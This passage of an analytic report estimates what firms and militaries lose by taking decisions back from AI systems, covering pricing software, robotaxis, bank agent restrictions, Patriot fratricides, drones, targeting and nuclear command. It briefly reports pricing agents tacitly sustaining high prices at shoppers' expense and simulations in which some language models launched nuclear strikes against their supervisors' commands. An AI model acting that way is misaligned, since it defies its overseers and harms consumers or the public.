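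Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races with a design of this kind would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent. Europe already has a version of it, usually called periodic auctions. According to ESMA's *Call for Evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026), continuous trading on public order books lost market share between 2022 and 2025, while batch auctions and some other forms of trading grew. Cboe's *European Equities Q1 2026 Review* (2026) puts periodic auctions at 7.9 per cent of European share trading in the first quarter of 2026, up from 5.2 per cent a year earlier.

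Fear of faster traders explains only part of this growth. The TRADE's *Europe increasingly becoming a patchwork of auctions and off-exchange trading, finds report* links some of it to European limits on dark trading, in which buyers and sellers don't display their orders in advance. The limits pushed orders out of dark trading, and many went to periodic auctions instead. The auctions also run alongside continuous trading, so they protect only the quotes that a slow market maker places in them.

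A batch auction removes most of the competitive penalty for being slow, and it lets every firm keep its software without having to trust a rival. It works because all orders pass through an exchange that can set the rules. Retailers sell through their own websites, with no such exchange between them and their customers.

### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change their prices within an hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week. The fastest retailers responded quickly when slower ones changed their prices. The daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest retailers for the same products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 per cent more.

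Speed may not have caused these gaps, since a fast retailer may also have lower costs. But in Brown and MacKay's model, speed alone can produce them. If a slow retailer cuts its price, a fast rival can follow at once, so the cut wins few customers. The slow retailer therefore has less reason to compete on price and charges more. The fast one sets its price a little below that and takes a larger share of the sales.

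For example, suppose two retailers each sell 12 items, minus 2 for every dollar of their own price and plus 1 for every dollar of their rival's. The items cost nothing to supply. If both retailers set their prices at the same moment, each charges $4 and earns $32. Then one switches to weekly prices while the other can still respond within the hour. If the weekly price is p, the fast retailer's best response is 3 + p/4. Anticipating this, the weekly retailer maximizes its profit by charging about $4.29, and earns $32.14. The fast retailer charges about $4.07 and earns $33.15.

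The slower retailer now earns about a dollar less than its rival but slightly more than it did before, because both now charge higher prices. If the rival can invest its extra dollar in taking more customers later, the slower retailer may eventually be worse off for having made the change.

Brown and MacKay also find that firms that can choose their speed choose different speeds, because each can gain by being either faster or slower than its rival. Their model, fitted to the five retailers, predicted prices 5 per cent higher on average, and profits 10 per cent higher, than if all five had set prices simultaneously. The fastest firms benefited most, at shoppers' expense.

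### Petrol stations that give up their pricing software

Slowing down cost the retailers in the dollar example so little because they began by competing hard. A firm whose software has already helped keep prices high has more to lose. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines German petrol stations, which could buy AI pricing software from about 2017. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, explain its method in a 2023 article with the same title.

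Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four behaviours changed abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them around mid-2017. Because adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits, the researchers relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, which reflects decisions at headquarters more than conditions at one station.

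Adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by about 15 per cent on average. In places with only two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where all of them had adopted than where none had. In an earlier draft, Assad and colleagues put the rise at 28 per cent for pairs of stations that had both adopted, and found no change where only one had. Once all the stations had adopted, each was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, so cutting prices stopped being worthwhile. Clark and Ershov add that they know of no direct evidence that any of the companies broke competition law.

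Suppose two neighbouring stations each earned a margin of 10 cents a litre before they bought the software and now earn 14. If one of them returns to human pricing, these results suggest that both margins could fall back to about 10. Both stations would then lose 29 per cent of their margin, so the competitive penalty for the one that withdrew would be close to zero. An agreement to withdraw together wouldn't help either station, because each would lose the same 4 cents.

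That calculation assumes that withdrawing the software would reverse the effect of adopting it, which may not be fully true. Managers who have seen that their customers will pay more may keep prices up without the software. The earlier draft's finding also concerns the two stations' average margin, so one station may have gained at the other's expense. Still, part of what a firm calls the cost of withdrawing may be lost profit from weak competition, and regulators have little reason to protect that profit.

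### Firms that withdrew while others went on

Direct evidence comes from firms that took authority back. In four recent cases, the losses ranged from almost nothing to the end of the business.

Zillow, an American property website, used pricing models to make offers on houses, which it then repaired and resold. In November 2021 it announced that it would stop, after writing down the value of its unsold houses by $304 million in a single quarter. It also planned to cut about 25% of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company expected. Opendoor, its larger rival, kept buying houses and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when the housing market weakened. By then Zillow had agreed to show Opendoor's offers to its users, so it kept a part in the business without owning the houses.

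Zillow stopped buying houses instead of handing the decisions back to people. It could afford to because it earned most of its profit from advertising. A firm that only bought houses would have had to improve its models or close.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, withdrew much less. In early 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it would hire people so that customers could always reach a human. Rivals such as PayPal and Affirm kept investing in AI, but shoppers tend to use whichever payment service the shop offers, so a change in Klarna's customer service gave these rivals little chance to win business. Klarna went public in New York that September,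 valued at about $15 billion. By November it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff, so the AI's work had grown even though Klarna had added a human option.

Robotaxis are the clearest case of a penalty that grew. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car also struck the pedestrian, then dragged them about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road in every city and later resumed some driving with people behind the wheel.

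Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its driverless cars running. A year after the accident it was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. The pause had given Waymo 14 months to add cars, cities and customers. But Cruise had also lost its permits, its chief executive and the trust of regulators, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from the pause.

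The American banks that tightened their controls in the autumn of 2026 did so at about the same time. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that by October, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley had restricted or blocked outside companies' AI agents that tried to use customers' accounts. The banks found it hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent's actions or the agent had gone rogue. These restrictions took back authority that customers had delegated, so an annoyed customer could move to a bank that lets agents in.

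In November, Reuters reported that some banks were also separating their own agents from critical systems and keeping test environments apart from daily operations. According to one of its sources, the break-in at Hugging Face had discouraged banks from adopting the latest AI models. It is too early to know what any of this costs. Several large competitors pulled back nearly together, within weeks of one another, so each has probably lost little business to the rest. The reports mention no agreement among the banks, which responded separately to the same bad news.

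The banks' restrictions on outside agents may also be temporary. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure login, told Daly that the banks were right to limit agents that lack verifiable credentials. Such credentials would let a bank check who had sent an agent and what it was allowed to do, which would remove much of the reason for blocking it.

### Why such cases understate the penalty

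A firm is most likely to withdraw authority from a system that works badly, and giving up a bad system costs little. Suppose ten retailers use pricing agents. For eight of them, the agents earn 3 more a month than employees would, and for the other two they earn 2 less. Only those two withdraw authority, and each gains 2 a month. Someone who studied only those two would conclude that withdrawing is profitable, although a retailer picked at random from the ten would lose 2 a month on average by withdrawing.

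Zillow, Klarna and Cruise all withdrew after something had gone wrong, so their cases are weak evidence of the penalty for a firm that wants authority back from a system that performs well. A firm might want this because its staff no longer understand what the system does. The known cases are also skewed because newspapers report dramatic reversals by famous companies and miss smaller ones, such as a wholesaler that switches off its ordering agent and loses a few customers.

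Better evidence would come from firms that withdrew for reasons unrelated to the quality of their systems. A supplier's long outage might force some retailers back to human pricing while their competitors kept using software, or a court might order one firm to stop using a product because of a patent dispute. The German study similarly used decisions at brand headquarters to separate the effect of the software from the characteristics of the stations that bought it.

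### Whether control is a commercial advantage

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), dispute the idea that competition punishes careful firms. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and they expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising it. They think poorly controlled AI will usually make too many mistakes to be worth using, which would give a firm that keeps good control an advantage over a reckless rival. Kulveit and colleagues predict nearly the opposite for firms that insist on strict oversight.

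Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for markets where a firm can push the cost of its mistakes onto others and customers can't judge how safe its products are. Competition there may well reward carelessness. They point out that many industries competed this way until regulation made firms bear the costs. They also leave military AI out of their argument.

In terms of the retail example, they claim that k, the harm a firm's agents do to the firm itself, is usually high. Zillow's case supports this, since the firm lost money on its own forecasting errors within months. So does the case of Opendoor, which carried on and lost more. Even in high-speed trading, lack of control can ruin a firm. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, one of the largest American market makers, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million and soon had to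 sell itself to a competitor.

The robotaxis support a narrower claim, because the firm with the better safety record won with cars that drive themselves. Waymo's engineers had control in the sense that the cars reliably behaved as intended, but no person decided when to brake. A firm can have this kind of control while delegating completely, so the commercial value of such control is not a reason to take decisions back. Klarna is ambiguous for a similar reason, since its customers got better access to people while the assistant took on more of the work.

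The petrol stations are evidence against the argument, or at least fall under its exception. The software's developers say that most buyers let it set prices without human intervention, and margins rose at drivers' expense. High-frequency traders also impose costs on others when they trade against out-of-date quotes, and the six fastest firms have profited from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about systems that often fail in ways that hurt their owner. A firm with such a system should expect to lose little by taking authority back, and may not need help from its rivals. Their argument weakens as systems become more reliable. Human approval then catches fewer errors but still takes as long and costs as much in wages, so firms that insist on it may begin to fall behind, as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

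### When every rival delegates its strategy

The software discussed so far makes small decisions, such as what price to set or what to order. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (2026), a theoretical paper in *Strategy Science*, models an industry in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its whole business model. Each agent chooses from a huge but finite set of business models. It predicts what each would earn over a fixed number of periods, adopts the one it expects to earn the most, observes the result and updates its predictions. It learns nothing about the options it doesn't try.

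The paper proves that in such an industry, each agent's predictions about the options it actually chooses eventually become almost perfect, and each choice is the best available according to those predictions. But the agent may be badly wrong about options it has never tried, and its accurate predictions about the others give it no reason to try them. The agents mostly stop trying new strategies long before they have tried everything in their catalogues.

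In the paper's example, two firms choose how much to produce. The market price is 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If both restrict output to 22.5 units, each earns about 1,013. If both compete normally, they produce 30 each and earn 900. Each firm's agent starts with rough guesses that restricting output will earn 837 and competing normally will earn 778. Both agents therefore restrict output, earn more than they predicted, and never try anything else, so the firms make cartel profits without having agreed to. Either firm could have earned 1,125 by producing 30 while its rival stayed at 22.5, but its agent never finds this out.

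People come in when a manager considers adding a business model that the agent's catalogue lacks. This is a limited return to human judgement, because the agent goes on choosing afterwards from the longer list. The search costs K and succeeds with probability η (eta). If it succeeds, the market is unsettled for d periods, and rivals may retaliate at a cost of φ (phi). With probability ω (omega), the market then becomes comfortable again and the firm saves s in every period. Otherwise fierce competition breaks out. The present value of carrying on undisturbed is V, and δ (delta) is what money next period is worth compared with money now. The manager should intervene only if

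η × δᵈ × (2ω − 1) × s ÷ (1 − δ) > K + φ + η × (1 − δᵈ) × V.

The left side is the expected gain, and the right side is the cost of searching, the cost of retaliation and the profits lost while the market settles. If the manager thinks fierce competition is at least as likely as a return to comfort, ω is at most one half, so the left side is zero or negative and intervention is never profitable.

Suppose η = 0.5, δ = 0.95, d = 4, ω = 0.8, s = 10, K = 10 and φ = 5. The expected gain from intervening is about 49. If the firm earns 50 per period, V is 1,000 and the cost is about 108, so the manager leaves the AI alone. If the firm earns 15 per period, V is 300 and the cost falls to about 43, so intervening is worthwhile. The better the AI has done for the firm, the less reason the manager has to intervene. Patient firms that can borrow at low interest rates are more likely to intervene, because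 they give more weight to savings that arrive late.

The formula may even make intervention look too attractive. It sets the loss from an outbreak of competition no higher than the saving the manager hoped for, although the text describes profits falling almost to nothing. The model also assumes that people can tell what is missing from a catalogue and that AI systems can't. Most of the evidence the paper cites for this gap dates from 2024 or earlier, and AI has advanced a good deal since. The paper leaves open how long the gap will last.

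As with the petrol stations, interfering here is costly mainly because it ends an arrangement that is profitable for every firm in the industry. Newcomers have no such profits to protect, so the paper predicts that new business models will come mostly from them. An established firm that has left strategy to its agents for years may lose business to one of them as a result.

### Signs of a large or small penalty

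A firm's penalty depends partly on how much useful work the AI does. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) finds significant productivity gains from AI in professional services and manufacturing, and smaller ones in markets that rely on manual work or in-person service. A law firm that gives up its agents is therefore likely to fall further behind its rivals than a hairdresser that does the same. The OECD also expects AI search tools and assistants to make it easier for customers to compare offers, which would raise the penalty for slow repricing.

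| What to look at | Penalty probably large | Penalty probably small |
|---|---|---|
| How customers choose | They take the best offer at that moment | They choose out of habit, trust or convenience |
| What the market's rules reward | Being first, even by a millionth of a second | The best price among orders that arrive in the same interval |
| How good the firm's AI system is | It decides better than the staff would | It makes expensive mistakes, as Zillow's did |
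| What rivals gain from extra business | Data, customers and coverage that win them still more, as with Waymo | A one-off gain in sales |
| What rivals are doing | Delegating more | Tightening their own limits, as the banks did |
| Where the firm earns its money | In the activity from which it withdraws AI | Mostly elsewhere |

A firm can also run a trial in which it returns pricing to employees for a random selection of its products and compares their sales and profits with those of the rest. Random selection avoids the bias towards weak systems. The trial should run long enough for competitors to respond, since the work of Brown and MacKay suggests that much of the effect on profits comes from rivals changing their own prices. It will still miss any advantage that takes years to build up, such as the one Waymo gained over Cruise.

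## Estimating the penalty for a military

An armed force can't measure its penalty in a trial against a real enemy, the way a retailer can let employees set some prices again and compare the sales. Most of what anyone knows about the military penalty therefore comes from a few wars. The penalty also varies by task within one force. A half-minute delay can be fatal when a missile is incoming, but it makes no difference when choosing which bridge to bomb tomorrow.

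### Missile and rocket defence

Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software tracks and classifies an object, but the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot's software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so many people would not call it AI, but it raises the same question of whether a person or the software should decide.

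John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, tells its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. They used it anyway in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to direct each step. No serious accident followed, and the Army came to trust the automatic mode.

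On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the battery had misclassified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and fired under its rules for self-defence.

Commanders then took back some authority. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second look before anything fired, but left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them, but because the software was still in automatic mode, the system fired an interceptor. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war had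 now hit friendly aircraft.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot batteries in the field, responded by forbidding them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before approval can be given, so in Hawley's view the decision removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did no harm. It was still in force when he wrote.

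The Air Force withdrew authority when the penalty for doing so was unusually low. In the first 30 days of the war, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter and 41,000 aircraft flights, according to a Defense Science Board count cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The penalty would be higher for an army under heavy bombardment with few aircraft of its own.

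### When human approval lets rockets through

Suppose rockets appear on a defender's radar at a rate of *r* per second, and the defender must decide whether to intercept each one within *t* seconds of its appearance. An officer approves each interception separately, taking *a* seconds for each. Every approved interceptor hits.

If *a* is more than *t*, approval always comes too late and every rocket gets through. If *a* is less than *t* and the rockets are at least *a* seconds apart, the officer finishes with each before the next appears, so requiring approval lets no additional rockets through.

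The remaining case is a barrage in which rockets arrive faster than the officer can approve interceptions. The nth rocket appears (n − 1)/r seconds after the first, and the officer finishes with it n × a seconds after the first. The officer is in time as long as

n ≤ (t − 1/r) ÷ (a − 1/r).

With t = 20, a = 5 and a rocket every 2 seconds (r = 0.5), this gives 18 ÷ 3 = 6. The defender can stop a salvo of six, but a seventh rocket would get through. If the barrage continues, the officer deals with one rocket every 5 seconds while an average of two and a half appear, so 60 per cent get through in the long run. In general, the long-run share that gets through is 1 − 1/(r × a).

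| Attack | Time to decide (t) | Who approves (a = 5) | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rocket every 10 seconds | 20 seconds | One officer, each rocket | None |
| Six rockets, 2 seconds apart | 20 seconds | One officer, each rocket | None |
| A long barrage, 2 seconds apart | 20 seconds | One officer, each rocket | 60% |
| The same barrage | 20 seconds | Three officers sharing the work | None |
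| The same barrage | 20 seconds | One officer, once for the whole barrage | None |
| Any attack from close range | 4 seconds | Any number of officers | All |

Adding officers helps when there are too many rockets, but not when there is too little time to decide on each one. A single approval for the whole barrage also works, but it covers everything the software classifies as a rocket, which may include a friendly aircraft.

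The nine missiles in Iraq arrived days apart on average, so the time each approval took mattered much more than the number of officers. The Air Force lengthened that time by moving the decision from the battery to a distant headquarters. Returning the decision to the battery's own crew, in semi-automatic mode, would have taken less authority from the automated system and probably been less dangerous, though Hawley thinks ballistic missiles need more automation than that mode provides.

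An enemy that knows a person approves every defensive shot also has a reason to build more rockets and launch them together. Hawley is wary of automation but accepts that defending against such a saturation attack requires a high degree of it. A defender could keep people in charge during scattered fire and switch to automatic mode only for a barrage, as long as the crew always knows which mode is on.

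The usual compromise is to leave the software in automatic mode with a person ready to veto it. Hawley doubts that this achieves much. People are bad at watching an uneventful screen for hours and then judging a situation in seconds, and with a poorly trained crew the system is in practice fully automatic. The penalty for a force that keeps such a veto may therefore be as small as the penalty for a firm that rubber-stamps its AI's decisions.

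People with full authority make fatal mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board for an attacking fighter and decided to shoot it down. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes that disaster, the Patriot shootings and a 2017 collision that killed ten American sailors partly to the way the military buys and develops software. If confusing displays are part of the cause, giving the decision back to a person who relies on the same displays may save fewer lives than a commander expects.

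### Drones under radio jamming

A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by watching its video over a radio link. Jamming often cuts that link in the last few hundred metres, and the drone misses. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if the link is lost.

The best-known figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, which the American think tank CSIS published in March 2025. Drones that needed constant manual control and a stable link hit their targets about 10 to 20 per cent of the time, while those with autonomous navigation did so about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. At the midpoints of these ranges, 100 drones would score 15 hits without autonomous navigation and 75 with it,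 so a force that gave it up would need about five times as many drones to do the same damage.

Bondar summarizes the gap as three to four times, which fits only the more cautious end of those ranges. The figures are also wartime estimates rather than trial results, so the autonomous drones may have had better crews or easier targets. CSIS adds that the drones are not very precise where Ukrainian forces expect only a strike within a reasonable radius. The gap also exists largely because of jamming. With clear radio links, a skilled pilot might do nearly as well by flying the drone all the way to the target.

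The number of drones affected has grown. According to Prometheus Root's *Kateryna Bondar*, a profile that cites her research, about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine had in one year were AI-enabled, or one in 200. By March 2026 a single Ukrainian maker, NORDA Dynamics, had delivered more than 50,000 terminal guidance modules to front-line units. Both sides have changed their jamming and software since Bondar's report, so the present gap in hit rates could be larger or smaller than the one she reported.

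Most of these drones have little authority. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that existing autonomy is limited to single tasks, such as tracking a target or steering the final approach. A person still chooses what to hit. An army could therefore ban drones from choosing their own targets and keep most of the benefit in Bondar's figures, as long as it let them finish an attack that a pilot had started. It would lose most of that benefit if it required a pilot's control until impact.

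Even that army could use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, as Russia and Ukraine both do. Jamming can't affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps control all the way to the target. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, but on some parts of the front it greatly reduces the penalty for doing without terminal guidance.

The penalty may also grow over time. Software that recognises targets now works at about 1 kilometre on average, up from 300 metres, but the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. According to CSIS, the software needs a constant supply of fresh combat data to stay accurate. An army that stopped using it for six months would have an outdated version when it started again.

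### Choosing targets and planning strikes

Missile defence software saves seconds, whereas targeting software mainly reduces the staff an army needs and lets it find more targets sooner. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps with a targeting cell of about 20 people had matched the efficiency of a cell of about 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps used Maven, a system that combines satellite images and other intelligence to suggest targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that AI had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza in 2021, whereas analysts had once produced 50 a year.

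An army that gave up such software would have to find and train the other 1,980 people, or settle for far fewer targets. Checking the software's suggestions properly is much less of a burden than doing without them. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported in 2024, citing intelligence officers, that staff often spent about 20 seconds approving each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, although they knew it was wrong about a tenth of the time. The Israeli military denied using software that identifies militants and said that analysts check every target independently.

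One person needs about half an hour to check 100 targets at 20 seconds each, and 33 hours at 20 minutes each, which is the work of five people on eight-hour shifts. Few armies would find it hard to spare them. The longer check also doesn't slow the strikes if aircraft and shells are the bottleneck, because an air force that can strike only 60 targets a day has no use for the other 40.

Mobile targets are an exception. If a rocket launcher drives away ten minutes after firing, a 20-minute check lets it escape every time. An army could shorten the check only for targets that are likely to move soon, but those are also the targets it is most likely to misidentify.

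Officials often say that AI currently advises and people decide, a description that would fit even if each approval took 20 seconds. The American military described its own operations this way in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

### Nuclear launch

Automating a nuclear launch saves minutes, which benefits a state only if it would lose its weapons, or the people who can order their use, in that time.

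Most nuclear powers try to avoid that position by keeping a secure second strike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes this as the assurance of being able to retaliate after an enemy's first nuclear strike. Suppose a state needs 50 warheads to make any attack on it pointless, and has 80 on submarines that an enemy can't find and 200 in silos at known locations. Its leaders can wait to see whether an alarm is real, even at the risk of losing every silo, and order the submarines to fire the next day. They gain almost nothing from automation, so the penalty for withdrawing it or never adopting it is almost zero. If all 280 warheads were in silos, the same leaders might have ten minutes to decide whether to launch them before they were destroyed.

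The Soviet Union had submarines and mobile missiles that could survive a first strike, but it still built Perimeter, a partly automatic retaliatory system that went on duty in 1985. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders feared that American missiles in West Germany could reach Moscow within minutes and kill everyone with the authority to order the surviving weapons launched.

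Perimeter would stay off unless leaders switched it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the leadership, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting the launch order to the missiles below. The designers had considered a version without the officers, but the Soviet leadership rejected it.

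Perimeter may even have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow anyway has less reason to fire on a warning that may be false. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A system that launched on satellite warnings alone might have started a war that night, but Perimeter would not have launched because it also required explosions on Soviet soil.

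The penalty for taking automation out of nuclear command depends on whether both the weapons and the chain of command could survive an attack. A state can protect that chain without automation, for example by giving several commanders in different places the authority to retaliate, although this increases the number of people who could start a war by mistake. A state whose weapons and chain of command are both secure gives up very little by promising to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, as the American and Chinese presidents did in 2024.

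AI may influence nuclear decisions even if it has no authority to launch weapons. According to Fujimoto and Benz, American plans for joint command use AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and one aim is to connect nuclear command and communications to the same network. A president with ten minutes to decide would still have the final say, but might have no time to question the software's analysis.

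### Automation that escalates by accident

So far, the penalty has been what a force loses by being slower. But speed also has military disadvantages, which should be subtracted from that loss. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, made this argument in *When Speed Kills* (2019).

Horowitz looks at how fast autonomous weapons can fight and how much less control people have over them. If both sides expect a war at machine speed, each may fear losing before its leaders can react. That gives each a reason to strike first in a crisis, or to give its weapons more authority in advance. Neither can easily reassure the other, because the difference between a weapon that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software, which satellites can't detect. But Horowitz doesn't think militaries will automate everything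 they can, because commanders want predictable weapons and have limited use for one that might attack the wrong target.

Accidents can also escalate when two automated forces interact, even if each works as its owner intended. Suppose that each side's software answers every attack with one that is 20 per cent stronger, to deter further attacks. After one stray shot, the 20th response is 38 times as strong as the shot itself. If each response takes 5 seconds, this happens in less than two minutes, before either government has understood how it began.

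Now suppose one side requires a person to approve each response, which takes ten minutes. That side makes ten of the 20 responses, so the same escalation takes more than an hour and a half, and the person can end it at any point by not firing back. One side can therefore slow the whole exchange even if the other keeps delegating to AI. The risk is that the first shot was deliberate, in which case the delay gives the attacker ten minutes without return fire.

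The evidence for this danger is suggestive but thin. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* describes a clash in 2003, two days after the Tornado's loss. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot took it for an enemy and fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. A person decided to fire, and the exchange ended after one shot. In a war game that the research organisation RAND ran for a 2020 study, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended, but one game among experts can show only that such escalation is plausible.

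Fujimoto and Benz also report simulations in which language models played national leaders. In the 2024 set, all five models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most chose violent or nuclear options in rare cases. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' commands. The models in both studies are now old, and playing a leader in a text simulation isn't much like running an air defence network, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would behave in such a role. They are still a reason to test current models before giving them that role.

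In the retail example, each firm's agents harmed both the firm and its rival. Accidental war is an extreme case, because the side whose software starts it suffers along with its rival. This should make withdrawing authority from AI more attractive to a military than the hit rates alone suggest. But accidental war is rare and its risk is hard to estimate, while the lost hits show up every day, so a commander in the field will probably give the risk of war too little weight.

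### Withdrawing in a crisis

In peacetime nobody is firing, so a force that takes authority back loses nothing immediately. It takes a risk only if a war might begin before it could hand authority back to its systems. A crisis raises that risk, makes commanders expect a barrage where they had planned for scattered fire, and leaves no time for training. The F-18 was shot down under a procedure that commanders had improvised within days of the first accident. The officer who gave the order either didn't fully know the procedure or forgot it under pressure.

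Yet the Air Force took away Patriot's authority in the middle of an invasion. It could do so because it controlled the sky and had more to fear from its own batteries than from Iraqi missiles. A force that was losing, or one that expected a surprise attack in peacetime, would have found this much harder. Fear of the enemy's next move seems to matter more than whether a war has formally begun.

False alarms are also most dangerous during a crisis, because each side already half expects an attack. A government that plans to withdraw authority from its fastest systems therefore has good reason to do so before a crisis, and to rehearse the change while mistakes are still harmless.

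### When the supplier sets the limits

A military buys much of its AI from companies, which can refuse to allow certain uses of their models. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested the consequences of such a refusal.

The Defense Department had used Anthropic's Claude models in military operations since 2024, according to a court order that Reason (2026) reprints. In January 2026, the department asked for the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security, and the department cancelled its contracts.

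The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes (Anthropic, 2026, appeal brief), so the case has run in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March. In August she ruled that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In Washington, a federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). The war had therefore made it harder for the company to keep its limits while the case went on.

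On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law as aimed at suppliers that might sabotage a product or steal data, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The court had not decided on the request by late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

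At the end of February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks and said that it contained similar limits. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, as saying that about 90 per cent of the classified AI work had left Anthropic by 10 September. The work on Maven had moved months earlier, and Michael expected the remaining work to move by the end of September. It is less clear how the department divided the work among other suppliers.

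Refusing therefore lost Anthropic a customer without making that customer delegate less to AI. The dispute was over future permission, and nothing in the court record suggests that Claude was firing weapons on its own. The designation also threatened more than the lost contracts, because the government, unlike most customers, can discourage others from buying. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale prospectus of lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation from government actions.

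The government's supporters also have a serious argument. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. A commander whose air defence depended on a company's consent would be right to worry. But this argument is about who may withdraw authority from the software, and it doesn't imply that the military should keep delegating.

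According to Constantin, a presidential memorandum in June bars vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model on which American forces depend unless the government approves first. The military can still take authority back from its AI whenever it chooses, but its suppliers now need the government's approval to do so. Even if Anthropic wins in court, the department does not have to give it the work back.

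## Estimating the penalty for an AI developer

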